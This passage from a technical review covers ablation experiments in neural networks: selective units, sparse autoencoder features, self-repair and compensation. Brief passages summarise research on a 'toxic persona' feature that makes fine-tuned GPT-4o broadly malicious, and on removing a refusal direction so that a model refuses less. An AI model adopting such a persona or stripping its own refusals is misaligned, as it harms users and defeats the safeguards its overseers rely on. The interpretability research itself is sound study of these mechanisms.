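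*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a smaller intervention on a model whose units lie on a sheet, with face-selective units clustered together. Suppressing the most selective tenth of the face units reduced face identification almost to zero but largely spared identification of bodies, scenes and objects. The clustering may make the model more localized than an ordinary classifier.

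Other evidence suggests a lot of redundancy within a class. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) ranks a classifier's feature maps by how strongly they concentrate on the tail of one Birman cat, then removes them in different orders and tests the network on images of other Birman cats. With 70 percent of the feature maps removed, the probability of the right answer was 0.61 if the tail-focused ones were removed first, 0.83 if the order was random and 0.88 if they were removed last. The order mattered, but even the most harmful of these orders left the class fairly recognizable to the network.

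### Why selectivity predicts overall harm so poorly

The choice of measure doesn't explain everything. In a network with ten classes, if removing a unit lowers accuracy on one class by 23 points, overall accuracy falls by 2.3 points unless other classes improve. An experimenter would easily notice that drop. Yet in the ten-class CIFAR-10 network of Morcos and colleagues, removing the more selective feature maps tended to do less harm.

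An overall score can make an important unit look irrelevant because gains on some classes can offset losses on others. Zhou and colleagues saw a few classes improve slightly after most ablations. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) gives an example from an audio model that sorts music by genre. Removing 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz improved the model's performance on country and pop, perhaps because those neurons had biased it towards the wrong genre.

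The selectivity index also leaves out a unit's effect on the output. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measured each feature map's contribution, which is how much it raises or lowers the score of the network's top answer on a given image. A very active feature map can lower that score. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these contributions to find groups of feature maps that act together, and matched each ImageNet class with the group that best tracked it. For the black widow spider, removing 2 percent of the feature maps greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across the classes they tested, they could eliminate recognition of a class by removing fewer feature maps when they chose them by contribution rather than by activation.

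Removing a unit may also do little harm because other units carry the same information. Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, removed 2,720 feature maps, one at a time, from networks trained on a hundred classes. When a removal did measurable harm, they replaced the missing map with an estimate computed from the eight feature maps in the same layer that best predicted it. This helped in 84 percent of cases and undid a median of 69 percent of the harm. Recovery correlated more strongly with the accuracy of the estimate (0.42) than with the feature map's information about the task (0.23). A feature map can therefore be very informative and still be replaceable. But the experimenters supplied the replacement, so the result shows that the information was available elsewhere in the layer, not that the network would have used it unaided.

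Barrett and colleagues named weight size as a better predictor of overall harm, and it was the only predictor that worked in Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which removing the 10% of neurons with the largest weights reduced two networks to chance accuracy on CIFAR-10. Another 20 rounds of training did not restore their accuracy, although retraining largely repaired the damage when any other group was removed.

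### Networks trained to be less selective

A selective unit can be important to a trained network even if the network could have learned the task without it. Zhou and colleagues found that the training method affects how much a network depends on single units. When they applied 50 percent dropout to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the largest class losses from removing single units there became much smaller, and overall accuracy fell by only 2 points. But the largest class losses grew in the layer before, so some of the dependence on single units seems to have moved there.

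Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, controlled selectivity directly. They trained networks to minimize

classification error − α × average selectivity

where a negative α penalizes selective units and a positive α rewards them. An ordinary ResNet18, trained on small photographs from ImageNet, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6 percent. With a moderate penalty, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6 percent. Selectivity could fall to 0.12 before accuracy was back at its ordinary level. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength they tried, and a strong reward reduced it to about 25 percent.

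Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the penalty had only moved selectivity from single units to directions that combine many units. They searched for the most class-selective directions and found that these too became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they stayed about equally selective whatever the penalty. In the other layers, then, the selectivity had not simply moved into combinations of units. The bed unit that Zhou and colleagues found and the ski-resort units that Bau and colleagues found were in the last convolutional layer. A network may therefore need a selective direction for each class near its output, even if it doesn't need selective units.

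Leavitt and Morcos argue that ablation can't show whether a network needs to learn selectivity, because it removes a unit from a network that has already learned to rely on it. A network can rely on selective units even if it could have learned the task without them. For example, suppose two networks must recognize four classes, A, B, C and D. The first has one unit for each class. The second has six units, one for each pair of classes, and each unit turns on for either class in its pair. The second network scores each class by adding the activations of the three units that respond to it.

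| Network, shown a picture of A | Score for A | Highest other score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per class, intact | 1 | 0 | A |
| One unit per class, without unit A | 0 | 0 | a guess |
| One unit per pair, intact | 3 | 1 | A |
| One unit per pair, without unit AB | 2 | 1 | A |

Both networks classify every input correctly when intact. Units have a selectivity of 1 in the first network and 0.5 in the second. A penalty on selectivity would favor the second network without reducing accuracy, which would show that the task doesn't require highly selective units. But if unit A is removed from the first network, that network can no longer recognize class A, because its later layers identify the class only from unit A's output.

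Leavitt and Morcos's results therefore don't contradict those of Zhou and colleagues. Leavitt and Morcos measured only overall accuracy, so their experiments don't show whether the less selective networks still had units whose removal would severely reduce accuracy on one class.

### Selectivity early in training

It is puzzling that networks develop class selectivity if they can do without much of it. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tracked selectivity in ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, as it learned ImageNet. Average selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (the first pass through the training images). Over the next few epochs, it fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

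They removed units at different stages of training, either most selective first or in random order. In the early and middle layers, removing selective units did the most harm in the first epochs, but removing random units did more harm at every stage. In the last group of layers, removing selective units did more harm than removing random ones throughout training. So even overall accuracy can show that selective units matter, if the units removed are close enough to the output.

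Ranadive and colleagues then penalized selectivity in the early and middle layers. A strong penalty from the start of training did lasting damage to accuracy, but the same penalty did little harm if it began after one epoch. They conclude that selective units in these layers are mostly left over from a brief period when the network depended on them. They speculate that the network first learns crude shortcuts, with later layers relying on class signals from earlier ones, and then replaces these shortcuts with better features.

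The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of selectivity, because the penalty could interfere with learning. Its strength was 20, so an average selectivity of 0.35 would add 7 to the training loss. A network that guesses at random among a thousand classes has a classification loss of about 6.9. At the start of training, reducing selectivity might therefore have lowered the training loss as much as learning the classes would have. A weak penalty from the start made little difference, which fits the results of Leavitt and Morcos. When the researchers removed the strong penalty after a few epochs, the network slowly recovered.

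### Selective units in larger models

Most of these experiments used fairly small networks. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) examined vision models with up to 5 billion parameters and language models with up to 30 billion, looking for neurons that respond to the same inputs in independently trained models. The number of these shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has only about four times as many shared ones.

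The shared neurons became more selective in larger models, while the rest remained less selective. Larger models may therefore contain more units like the bed detector, but as a smaller fraction of all units. Removing one might not still reduce performance on a class by 20 points, because a larger model may also have more units that carry the same information.

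## Single sparse autoencoder features: when one is enough

A unit such as the bed detector is part of the network, whereas an SAE feature comes from a second network trained on the first one's activations. Researchers hope that features correspond more closely than single units to what the network represents. If they do, ablating one should cause a more specific deficit. So far, ablating one feature usually has a measurable but small effect. Most of the large reported effects come from removing several features, or the activations' entire component along a feature's direction.

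### How to ablate one feature

A sparse autoencoder's encoder turns an activation vector x into a code z, with one entry per feature. Its decoder sums the features' directions, weighted by these entries. The result, x̂, approximates x, and the difference e = x − x̂ is the reconstruction error.

To ablate feature j, which has direction d, a researcher encodes x, sets the entry z_j to zero, decodes the altered code and adds e back:

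x′ = (x̂ − z_j d) + e = x − z_j d

The network then continues computing from x′, which lacks only the feature's contribution. Without the last step, the network would receive x − z_j d − e, and any change in its output would reflect the loss of both the feature and everything the autoencoder failed to capture.

The autoencoder's reconstruction error can easily change the output more than removing the feature does. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10 in the intact model, 7 when the reconstruction x̂ replaces the original activation x, and 6.5 when the researcher also zeroes the feature. Comparing 6.5 with 10 would attribute the full drop of 3.5 to the feature, although the autoencoder's error causes 3 of it.

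In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) handle the autoencoder's reconstruction error in two ways. When they ablate sets of features, they add the error back. When they ablate single features, they leave it out and compare the result with a run on the unablated reconstruction, x̂, which also lacks the error. Both methods isolate the effect of the ablated features, but the second does so in a network that the autoencoder has already slightly impaired.

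### Features for a single word

The easiest features to test are those tied to one token, because we know in advance which output their removal should impair. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched 3.9 million features in six language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They chose to ablate features whose direction is much closer to one token's embedding (the vector that represents the token at the model's input) than to any other's. They subtracted each feature's contribution wherever it was active in a sample of web text and recorded the change in that token's logit. As controls, they ablated other features from the same autoencoder with similar average activations.

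The tests covered 208 combinations of model, autoencoder and layer. In 178 of them, deleting the word features lowered the word's logit significantly more than deleting the controls, even after a correction for the number of tests. The average effects were modest and varied a lot with the kind of word:

| Kind of word | Average change in logit | Features that changed it by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
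| Numbers and digits | −0.522 | 58% |
| Function words | −0.220 | 38% |
| Proper nouns | −0.070 | 13% |
| Content nouns | −0.063 | 13% |
| Abbreviations | −0.033 | 9% |

If the other logits stay the same, a change of −0.063 multiplies the odds of the word by e^−0.063, or about 0.94. For numbers, the factor is about 0.59. The change of −0.063 is more representative because content nouns make up half of the features, but it is still a larger effect than is typical. In six of the seven pairings of model and autoencoder that Cho and colleagues tested at every depth, the median change was between −0.002 and −0.027.

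Deleting a feature lowered the logit more in layers near the output. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with a public set of autoencoders called GemmaScope, the average drop was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. But deletions in early layers caused more disruption in the layers that followed. The measure may also understate what some features do. The logit measures how strongly the model expects a token to come next, but many of these features are active while the model is reading the word they represent, and text seldom repeats a word immediately.

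Cho and colleagues also ranked all the tokens by decoding the altered activations at the same layer as if they were the model's final ones. They counted a word as recovered if its rank after the ablation was within twice its former rank. For LlamaScope, a set of autoencoders for Llama models, this happened 96 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 62 to 71 percent for most of the other sets. They conclude that LlamaScope features are locally redundant, which means other features in the layer also carry the word. Because the ranking comes from the layer where the ablation took place, this recovery doesn't involve compensation by later layers.

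This conclusion fits badly with another result in the same paper. The seventh pairing, Llama 3.1 with LlamaScope, had a median logit change of −0.374, by far the largest. The recovery rate can be high even when scores fall substantially, because a word that scores far above the others can lose much of its score and keep its rank, and a word that falls from 40th to 80th still counts as recovered.

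### One feature or several

A small change in a score affects behavior only if it changes the answer. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an autoencoder on the last stage of a network that sorts photographs into 70 families of aircraft. Sharma picked eight features that matched visible things such as landing gear or cabin windows, and suppressed each one on the 50 image patches where it was most active. Suppressing a feature across the whole image lowered the right class's score by an average of only 0.098, compared with a run on the reconstructed activations, and changed no predictions. Suppressing random features had almost no effect, but this is a weak control because a random feature is usually inactive on any given image.

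Blurring the region of the photograph around the patch lowered the correct class's score by 4.5 and changed 22 percent of predictions, while blurring a random region of the same size changed 4.5 percent of predictions. The blur was a much bigger intervention than removing one feature, because it removed everything visible in the region. The network evidently uses important information from these regions, and each feature carries only a small part of it.

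Removing a set of features can do far more damage than removing one. Hoang and colleagues tested the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on prompts that assign labels to groups of trigger words. In one prompt, the model has to answer "find" when "produce" and "smell" both appear in a list of otherwise unrelated words. Nine features in a middle layer were active at the last token of nearly all such prompts. On prompts that the intact model always got right, removing all nine at that token reduced accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent. Removing nine other features with similar activation frequency and strength left accuracy at 93.6 percent on average over 20 trials.

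This is a large deficit with good controls, but it is probably not specific to the task. Judging from the reported overlap, the nine features include four of the five that the same method selected for a copying task, so the set seems to serve something more general, such as finding an earlier match in the prompt. Hoang and colleagues also note that the result doesn't show that each feature is necessary by itself.

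Many small contributions can together decide an answer even if none does alone. If a lead of 4 logits includes 0.6 from each of the nine features, you have to remove most of them to change the answer. Feature effects do seem to add up roughly like this. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) took the 16 most active features on each prompt, removed hundreds of random subsets of them, and tried to predict the output by adding up a fixed effect for each feature. For subject-verb agreement in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the sum typically explained about 98 percent of the variation. Features interacted in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behavior, but many of the interactions were small. Each fixed effect is an average over cases in which many of the other features are also missing, so it may differ from the effect of removing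 that feature alone from an intact model.

Language features are an exception. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) identifies two features that are much more active on French than on other languages. In some layers, removing both impaired the prediction of French text by more than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. For Spanish and Japanese, the separate effects added up to the joint effect. Partial duplication between the two features could explain the French result, as it could for the four neurons in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*.

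Removing many features doesn't guarantee a large deficit either. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines how a 70-billion-parameter Llama model sometimes corrects itself while researchers manipulate its activations. Removing 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the self-correction rate from 3.8 to 2.8 percent, while removing matched random sets of features gave a rate of 4.2 percent. Either most of the behavior depends on something else, or the researchers picked the wrong features.

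### A feature for unfamiliar names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports probably the strongest published case of one feature controlling a broad behavior. Chat models often decline to answer questions about people or things they know nothing about. To find out what triggers this, the researchers asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed each one as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for the feature that best separated unknown names from known ones across all four categories. The feature they found is active on "Michael Joordan", for example, while a similar feature for known names is active on "Michael Jordan".

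They removed this feature's direction by editing the weights. From every matrix that writes to the residual stream, they subtracted the part that writes along the direction, so no layer could use it. After this edit, the 2-billion-parameter chat model declined to answer far fewer of the 100 questions about unknown names. When they instead added the feature, the model declined nearly every time and even refused to answer a question about a famous player.

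Ferrando and colleagues' result is more convincing because nothing in how they selected the feature favored an effect on refusal. They took it from an autoencoder trained on the base model and chose it only for its response to names. Arditi and colleagues, by contrast, chose their refusal direction partly because removing it reduced refusal.

The controls are less complete, because adding the chosen feature was compared with adding ten random ones, but removing it was not compared with removing others. The effects were also weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1. The edit removed everything along the direction at every layer and token, which is more than the feature's own contribution at one layer, so it is strictly a directional ablation that used a direction from an autoencoder.

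The feature seems to affect whether the model looks up facts about a name, while the facts themselves are stored elsewhere. Ferrando and colleagues found that its direction suppresses attention to the name in later heads that normally retrieve those facts. Like the shared refusal features that Joad and colleagues found, it influences whether the model answers.

Language features have better evidence of specificity, although the main experiments removed two at a time. Deng and colleagues identified the features most active on one language compared with the rest, across ten languages and three models. Removing the directions of a language's top two features made the model much worse at predicting text in that language and had far less effect on the others. *LangFIR* (2026) found the same in Llama 3.1, except that removing the English features made almost no difference in most layers, perhaps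 because the model represents English together with general concepts.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice about cars. Out of 2.1 million features, they tested the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. The feature they call the toxic persona had the strongest influence. Adding it to the original model produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the altered models suppressed them.

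Subtracting a multiple of a direction is different from ablating the feature. If the feature has an activation of 3, ablation removes 3 and leaves zero, while subtracting 10 leaves −7, which may push the model towards good behavior. The experiment therefore shows that the feature influences the model's behavior, but not that it is necessary for that behavior. Nine other features, many related to sarcasm, also worked both when added and when subtracted. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) extends the method to open Gemma models, again by adding and subtracting directions.

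### Whether selection scores predict the effect

All these studies had to choose a few features from thousands or millions, usually based on when the features are active. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested whether scores used to choose features this way predict the effect of an intervention. They asked the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and it gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that ranked first on a statistical importance score barely changed this. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the right answer. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, but it illustrates them well.

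A feature can score well without affecting the output. Suppose two features are always equally active, but later layers use only the second. Both correlate equally well with the output, yet removing the first does nothing. No amount of ordinary data can show which one the later layers use, because neither is ever active without the other.

The model's gradient g can distinguish them. It records how much the output would change for a small change in each activation. For the ablation of feature j at one token, the predicted change in the output is

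(x′ − x)·g = −z_j (d·g)

By this estimate, a feature matters only if it is active and the output is sensitive to its direction. Scores based on activity alone don't measure this sensitivity.

In four pairings of model and autoencoder, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the change for 91 to 97 percent of the single-feature ablations that had any effect. A regression on the feature's activity was correct for 17 to 35 percent. Its scores could fall below chance because a prediction of no change counted as wrong, and the regression made many of those. It used only the feature's activity at the last token of the prompt, while many features were active only at earlier tokens.

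Sets of features chosen by gradient also had larger effects when ablated on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, in every combination of model and task. They did better on average than sets chosen by the more elaborate importance score in three of the four models.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports similar success with 303 single-feature ablations in Pythia-410M, a small language model. A prediction based on how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the total change in those probabilities. The size of the feature's activation alone reached 0.896. This need not contradict Guo and colleagues, because a larger edit generally changes the output more, but the size of the edit doesn't show whether a particular answer becomes more or less likely.

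These results make some failed single-feature ablations less informative. Sharma chose aircraft features because they were varied and easy to recognize, and Hoang and colleagues chose theirs because they were nearly always active. Neither criterion picks out the features whose removal does the most damage.

### When the answer depends on the autoencoder

The effect of ablating a word's feature can depend on which autoencoder the feature comes from, even when both autoencoders were trained on the same layer. In layer 22 of the small Gemma 2 model, Cho and colleagues found a feature for "al", as in "et al.", in each of two autoencoders. Ablating one feature lowered the word's logit by 0.38, and ablating the other lowered it by 2.72.

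The same holds for sets of features. Hoang and colleagues repeated their experiment with three equal-sized autoencoders that enforce sparsity differently. ReLU autoencoders are trained with a penalty on activations, TopK autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the largest activations, and Matryoshka autoencoders are a TopK variant with nested dictionaries. The table shows accuracy after the ablation, with the number of features removed in brackets.

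| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from a repeated sequence | 95.7% (5) | 65.1% (5) | 64.3% (4) |
| Labels for trigger words | 76.5% (25) | 18.4% (9) | 19.9% (14) |
| Rules about invented words | 71.3% (78) | 47.1% (22) | 17.9% (20) |
| Translating words | 89.9% (27) | 72.9% (14) | 66.0% (16) |

On the rules task, removing 20 Matryoshka features did much more harm than removing 78 ReLU features. The network, layer and task were the same, so the function might have seemed fairly concentrated to a researcher with only the Matryoshka autoencoder and distributed to one with only the ReLU autoencoder.

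The effect of ablating one feature seems to depend partly on how many features are active for each token. Cho and colleagues compared TopK autoencoders of the same size on one layer. When the autoencoder could use 25 features per token, ablating a word feature lowered the word's logit by 0.152 on average. The drop was 0.094 with 50 features, 0.060 with 75, and 0.036 with 100. The trend is clear in the averages but very weak across individual features. Autoencoders that use a threshold for each feature, instead of a fixed number of features per token, showed no trend, so the number of active features can't be the whole explanation.

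Suppose a network represents a word by a component of 4 along one direction. One autoencoder might assign this to a single feature with an activation of 4, and another might split it between two nearly identical features with activations of 2. Ablating one feature removes the whole signal in the first case and half of it in the second, though the network is the same. Ablating the direction itself would remove all 4 in both cases. The results for unfamiliar names and for languages came from directional ablation, which is a reason to trust them more than the single-feature results.

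Failing to find one crucial feature is weak evidence that the network distributes a function, because the autoencoder may have split something that is unified in the network. A sharp deficit after ablating one feature is better evidence about localization. Ablation subtracts a particular vector from the network's own activations, so if it abolishes a behavior and good controls do not, the result holds regardless of how the researcher found the vector. But the result applies only to that vector, which might not have turned up with a different autoencoder.

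Autoencoder features separate influences on the output better than random directions in the same space do. Ma and colleagues compared the 16 features on each prompt with random rotations of them, which span the same space and have the same sum. The effects of the original features added up better in all 18 comparisons. For agreement in the Mistral model, rotation raised the unexplained variation from about 2 percent to 12 percent.

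Agreement between two autoencoders also varies with the kind of word. Cho and colleagues counted how many later layers were disturbed by deleting each feature, and treated two autoencoders as agreeing on a matched feature if their counts differed by no more than two. The autoencoders agreed on 93 percent of matched features for code and mathematics but only 29 percent for function words, perhaps because these common words involve many features that an autoencoder can combine in different ways.

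## Whether the rest of the network compensates, and what the ablation itself adds

The fall in performance after an ablation is only an indirect measure of what the removed part was doing. Other parts of the network may change their output and make up some of the loss, which makes the part look less important than it was. Removing a part that performs a localized function may therefore cause no visible deficit. The ablation may also push an activation outside its normal range and disrupt other functions, which usually makes the removed part look more important than it was.

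### Layers and heads that make up for a loss

In *The Hydra Effect*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the importance of each layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They used two measures. A layer's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is the amount that logit falls when the researchers swap in the layer's output from another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because the swap removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it.

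The difference came from changes in later layers. In the examples examined closely, removing one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the top answer. Late layers of neurons, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. On average, these changes compensated only partly for the removal. Dropout can't explain the compensation, because this model was trained without dropout.

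Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect after removing single attention heads, on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the difference of 0.3 as self-repair. In models of several sizes and families, they found some self-repair after removing many of the heads in later layers. It was usually partial, and it varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's own contribution, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

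Part of this self-repair is only a matter of scale. Just before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector and lowers this number to S′, so everything that remains counts for more. If the right token's logit was L, the head's direct effect was d, and no later layer changes its output, the logit changes by

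(S/S′ − 1) × L − (S/S′) × d

With L = 15, d = 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2 percent change in scale offsets more than half of the loss, even though no other part of the network has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30 percent of self-repair to this effect. Zero ablation can distort the scale especially severely. In a small model, zeroing one head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's own contribution to that logit had been positive.

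Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the self-repair to small sets of neurons that normally erase some of the output of earlier components, and erase less of it once the head is removed. The neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear explanation.

### Backups and counterweights

A later part can offset a loss by starting to help or by ceasing to oppose. In this invented example, a core part contributes 3 to the margin by which the right answer wins:

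| | Core | Later part | Everything else | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, network intact | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Backup, core removed | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Counterweight, network intact | 3 | −1 | 4 | 6 |
| Counterweight, core removed | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

In both networks, removing a core that contributes 3 lowers the output by only 2. In one, the backup replaces part of the core's contribution, while in the other, the counterweight stops subtracting from that contribution and nothing replaces the core.

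Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, argue that backup components compensate for removed ones. They studied the smallest GPT-2 on the task that Schiffman also used, in which a sentence about Mary and John should end with "Mary". Earlier work had identified three attention heads that help copy the right name to the output, along with eight backup heads. Removing the first three changes the margin between the names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing the backup heads together with the first three does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

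Removing a completely dormant backup head from the intact network has no effect, so this test can't distinguish it from an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues therefore measured the effect of removing each head with and without the three main heads present, and ranked heads by how much the effect grew when the main heads were absent. This ranking put a known backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best ranking that used only the intact model.

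The response also depended on which heads were missing. When they first removed other trios of heads that did about as much damage, the ranking performed no better than chance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) similarly reports that compensation in a vision model depended on what a removed block had computed, not on how large the disturbance was.

### Every ablation as a dose

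Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most of the apparent compensation comes from counterweights. They asked four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. They measured each verdict as the difference between the logits of words like "true" and words like "false".

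One neuron in Llama 3, and two in each of the other models, accounted for much of this verdict. Giving these core neurons the activations they have on the partner statement removed between 52.7 percent (Llama 3) and 56.6 percent (Mistral) of the margin. This intervention reverses the core's signal rather than just removing it. If the margin changes in proportion to the signal, removing the signal would reduce the margin by about half as much, or roughly a quarter. Even after the reversal, the remaining margin favored the right verdict on average, so the verdict doesn't depend on the core neurons alone.

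To compare interventions, Ahmad and colleagues put them all on one scale. Take a prompt and its partner, and let m be the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two. Let Δ be its activation on the partner minus its activation on the prompt itself. Setting the neuron to a value v then gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was. A dose of 0 removes whatever distinguishes the two prompts, and a dose of −1 gives the neuron its activation on the partner. Suppose the neuron's activation is 2 on one prompt and 6 on the other, so that m = 4 and Δ is 4 for the first prompt and −4 for the second:

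| Neuron set to | Dose on the first prompt (normally 2) | Dose on the second prompt (normally 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | −2 |

Zeroing this neuron doubles its signal on the first prompt and reverses it at double strength on the second, rather than removing it. Both resulting values lie outside the signal's natural range of −1 to 1. An experimenter who averaged over the two prompts might see little change and conclude that the neuron was unimportant.

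If the reference set contains equal numbers of true and false statements, mean ablation gives a dose of about zero on average, but the dose on a single pair can be far from zero. If the overall mean is 4 and a pair has activations of 4.8 and 5.2, the dose on the first prompt is 2 × (5 − 4)/0.4 = 5. The largest dose Ahmad and colleagues found for mean ablation was 5.1. With swap ablation, the dose depends largely on which input happens to supply the replacement activation. An input of the same kind gives a dose near 1, which changes almost nothing, and an input of the opposite kind gives a dose near −1.

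Zero is sometimes a sensible replacement value. In the Italian LSTMs where one unit encoded both singular and plural, its values for the two had opposite signs, so setting it to zero should come close to removing its signal. Directional ablation also sets a component to zero, but that component's normal values may all be on the same side of zero. If harmful requests average 6 along a refusal direction and harmless ones average 2, removing the direction moves a harmful request to 0, past the harmless average. Some of the loss of refusal could then come from overshooting that average.

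### Opposition that was already there

Ahmad and colleagues next tested how later parts respond as the core's dose changes. They selected 81 directions, many of them single neurons, whose weights promote or suppress words for truth or falsity. At each dose they measured a direction's contribution to the verdict, meaning the amount the margin fell when they gave that direction its activation on the partner prompt. Within the natural range, most contributions fitted a straight line:

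contribution = b + γλ

Here each direction has its own constants b and γ, though b can differ between true and false statements. A direction with a negative γ is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. A direction with a positive γ is a relay. It passes the core's signal on, so ablating the core removes more than the core's direct contribution. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. One counterweight in Gemma 2 contributed −2.1 in the intact model, and its contribution rose to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the core's signal.

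If a backup switched on only after a large loss, the response would stay flat and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½, where the typical error was 9 percent of a direction's range of response. Slope size also correlated with how closely a direction's input weights matched the core's output (0.55 to 0.82 across the models), so the connection seems to be part of the trained network and not a product of the ablation. The change of scale that Rushing and Nanda described explained at most 4.5 percent of the response.

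Testing five doses can't rule out other smooth curves, and the study covers one task at one token. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that some parts may really switch on only after an ablation. They also examined the Mary and John task in the smallest GPT-2, where seven of the ten heads they could test fitted a line, and all seven were counterweights.

The two accounts can fit the same part. A part with b = 1 and γ = −1 contributes 1 − 1 = 0 in the intact network and 1 when the core's signal is gone. It would count as a dormant backup under Gong and colleagues' method, but it also follows Ahmad and colleagues' straight line. Halving the core's signal could separate the two cases, because a part on the line would then contribute 0.5, while a backup with a threshold might still contribute nothing. Gong and colleagues removed the main heads completely, so their results fit either possibility.

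### Less repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured several kinds of repair together on the Mary and John task. They removed heads that retrieve the right name and split the result into

harm = D − R − B − N

where D is the direct contribution lost, R is the opposition released by heads that normally suppress the retrieved name, B is the net change in all the other heads and neuron layers, and N is the effect of the final rescaling. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Released opposition supplied 0.32 of this and the other parts supplied 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for rescaling. B doesn't distinguish true backups from counterweights that the researchers hadn't identified.

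They then compared six Pythia models, removing enough in each to lose 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model made up 0.55 logits, so its margin ended slightly higher than before. In the 12-billion-parameter model, 0.38 logits of the loss remained. The smaller model normally suppresses the retrieved name by 1.1 logits, about a quarter of its margin, so it can recover a lot by suppressing the name less. The larger model suppresses it by only 0.2 logits, and its other heads also responded much more weakly to the removal.

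Someone who tested these heads only in the smallest model would have concluded that they contribute nothing. If the pattern extends beyond this task, localized functions should be easier to detect by ablation in larger models, because less of the loss is hidden. Gupta and colleagues found the same trend in OPT, a second family of models, but again only for retrieving names.

### Four neurons that fail together

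Compensation can also hide the importance of a group until the whole group is gone. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reports the effect of masking (setting to zero) every combination of four critical neurons in a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters:

| Neurons masked | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 |
| All four | about 1,586,000 |

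In the 3-billion-parameter version, masking three of the four critical neurons gave perplexities between 15 and 30, and masking all four gave about 387,000. If masking each neuron multiplied the perplexity by a fixed factor, whichever others were masked, masking all four would raise it only to about 19.6. The actual result is worse than guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 128,000 tokens, which would give a perplexity of about 128,000.

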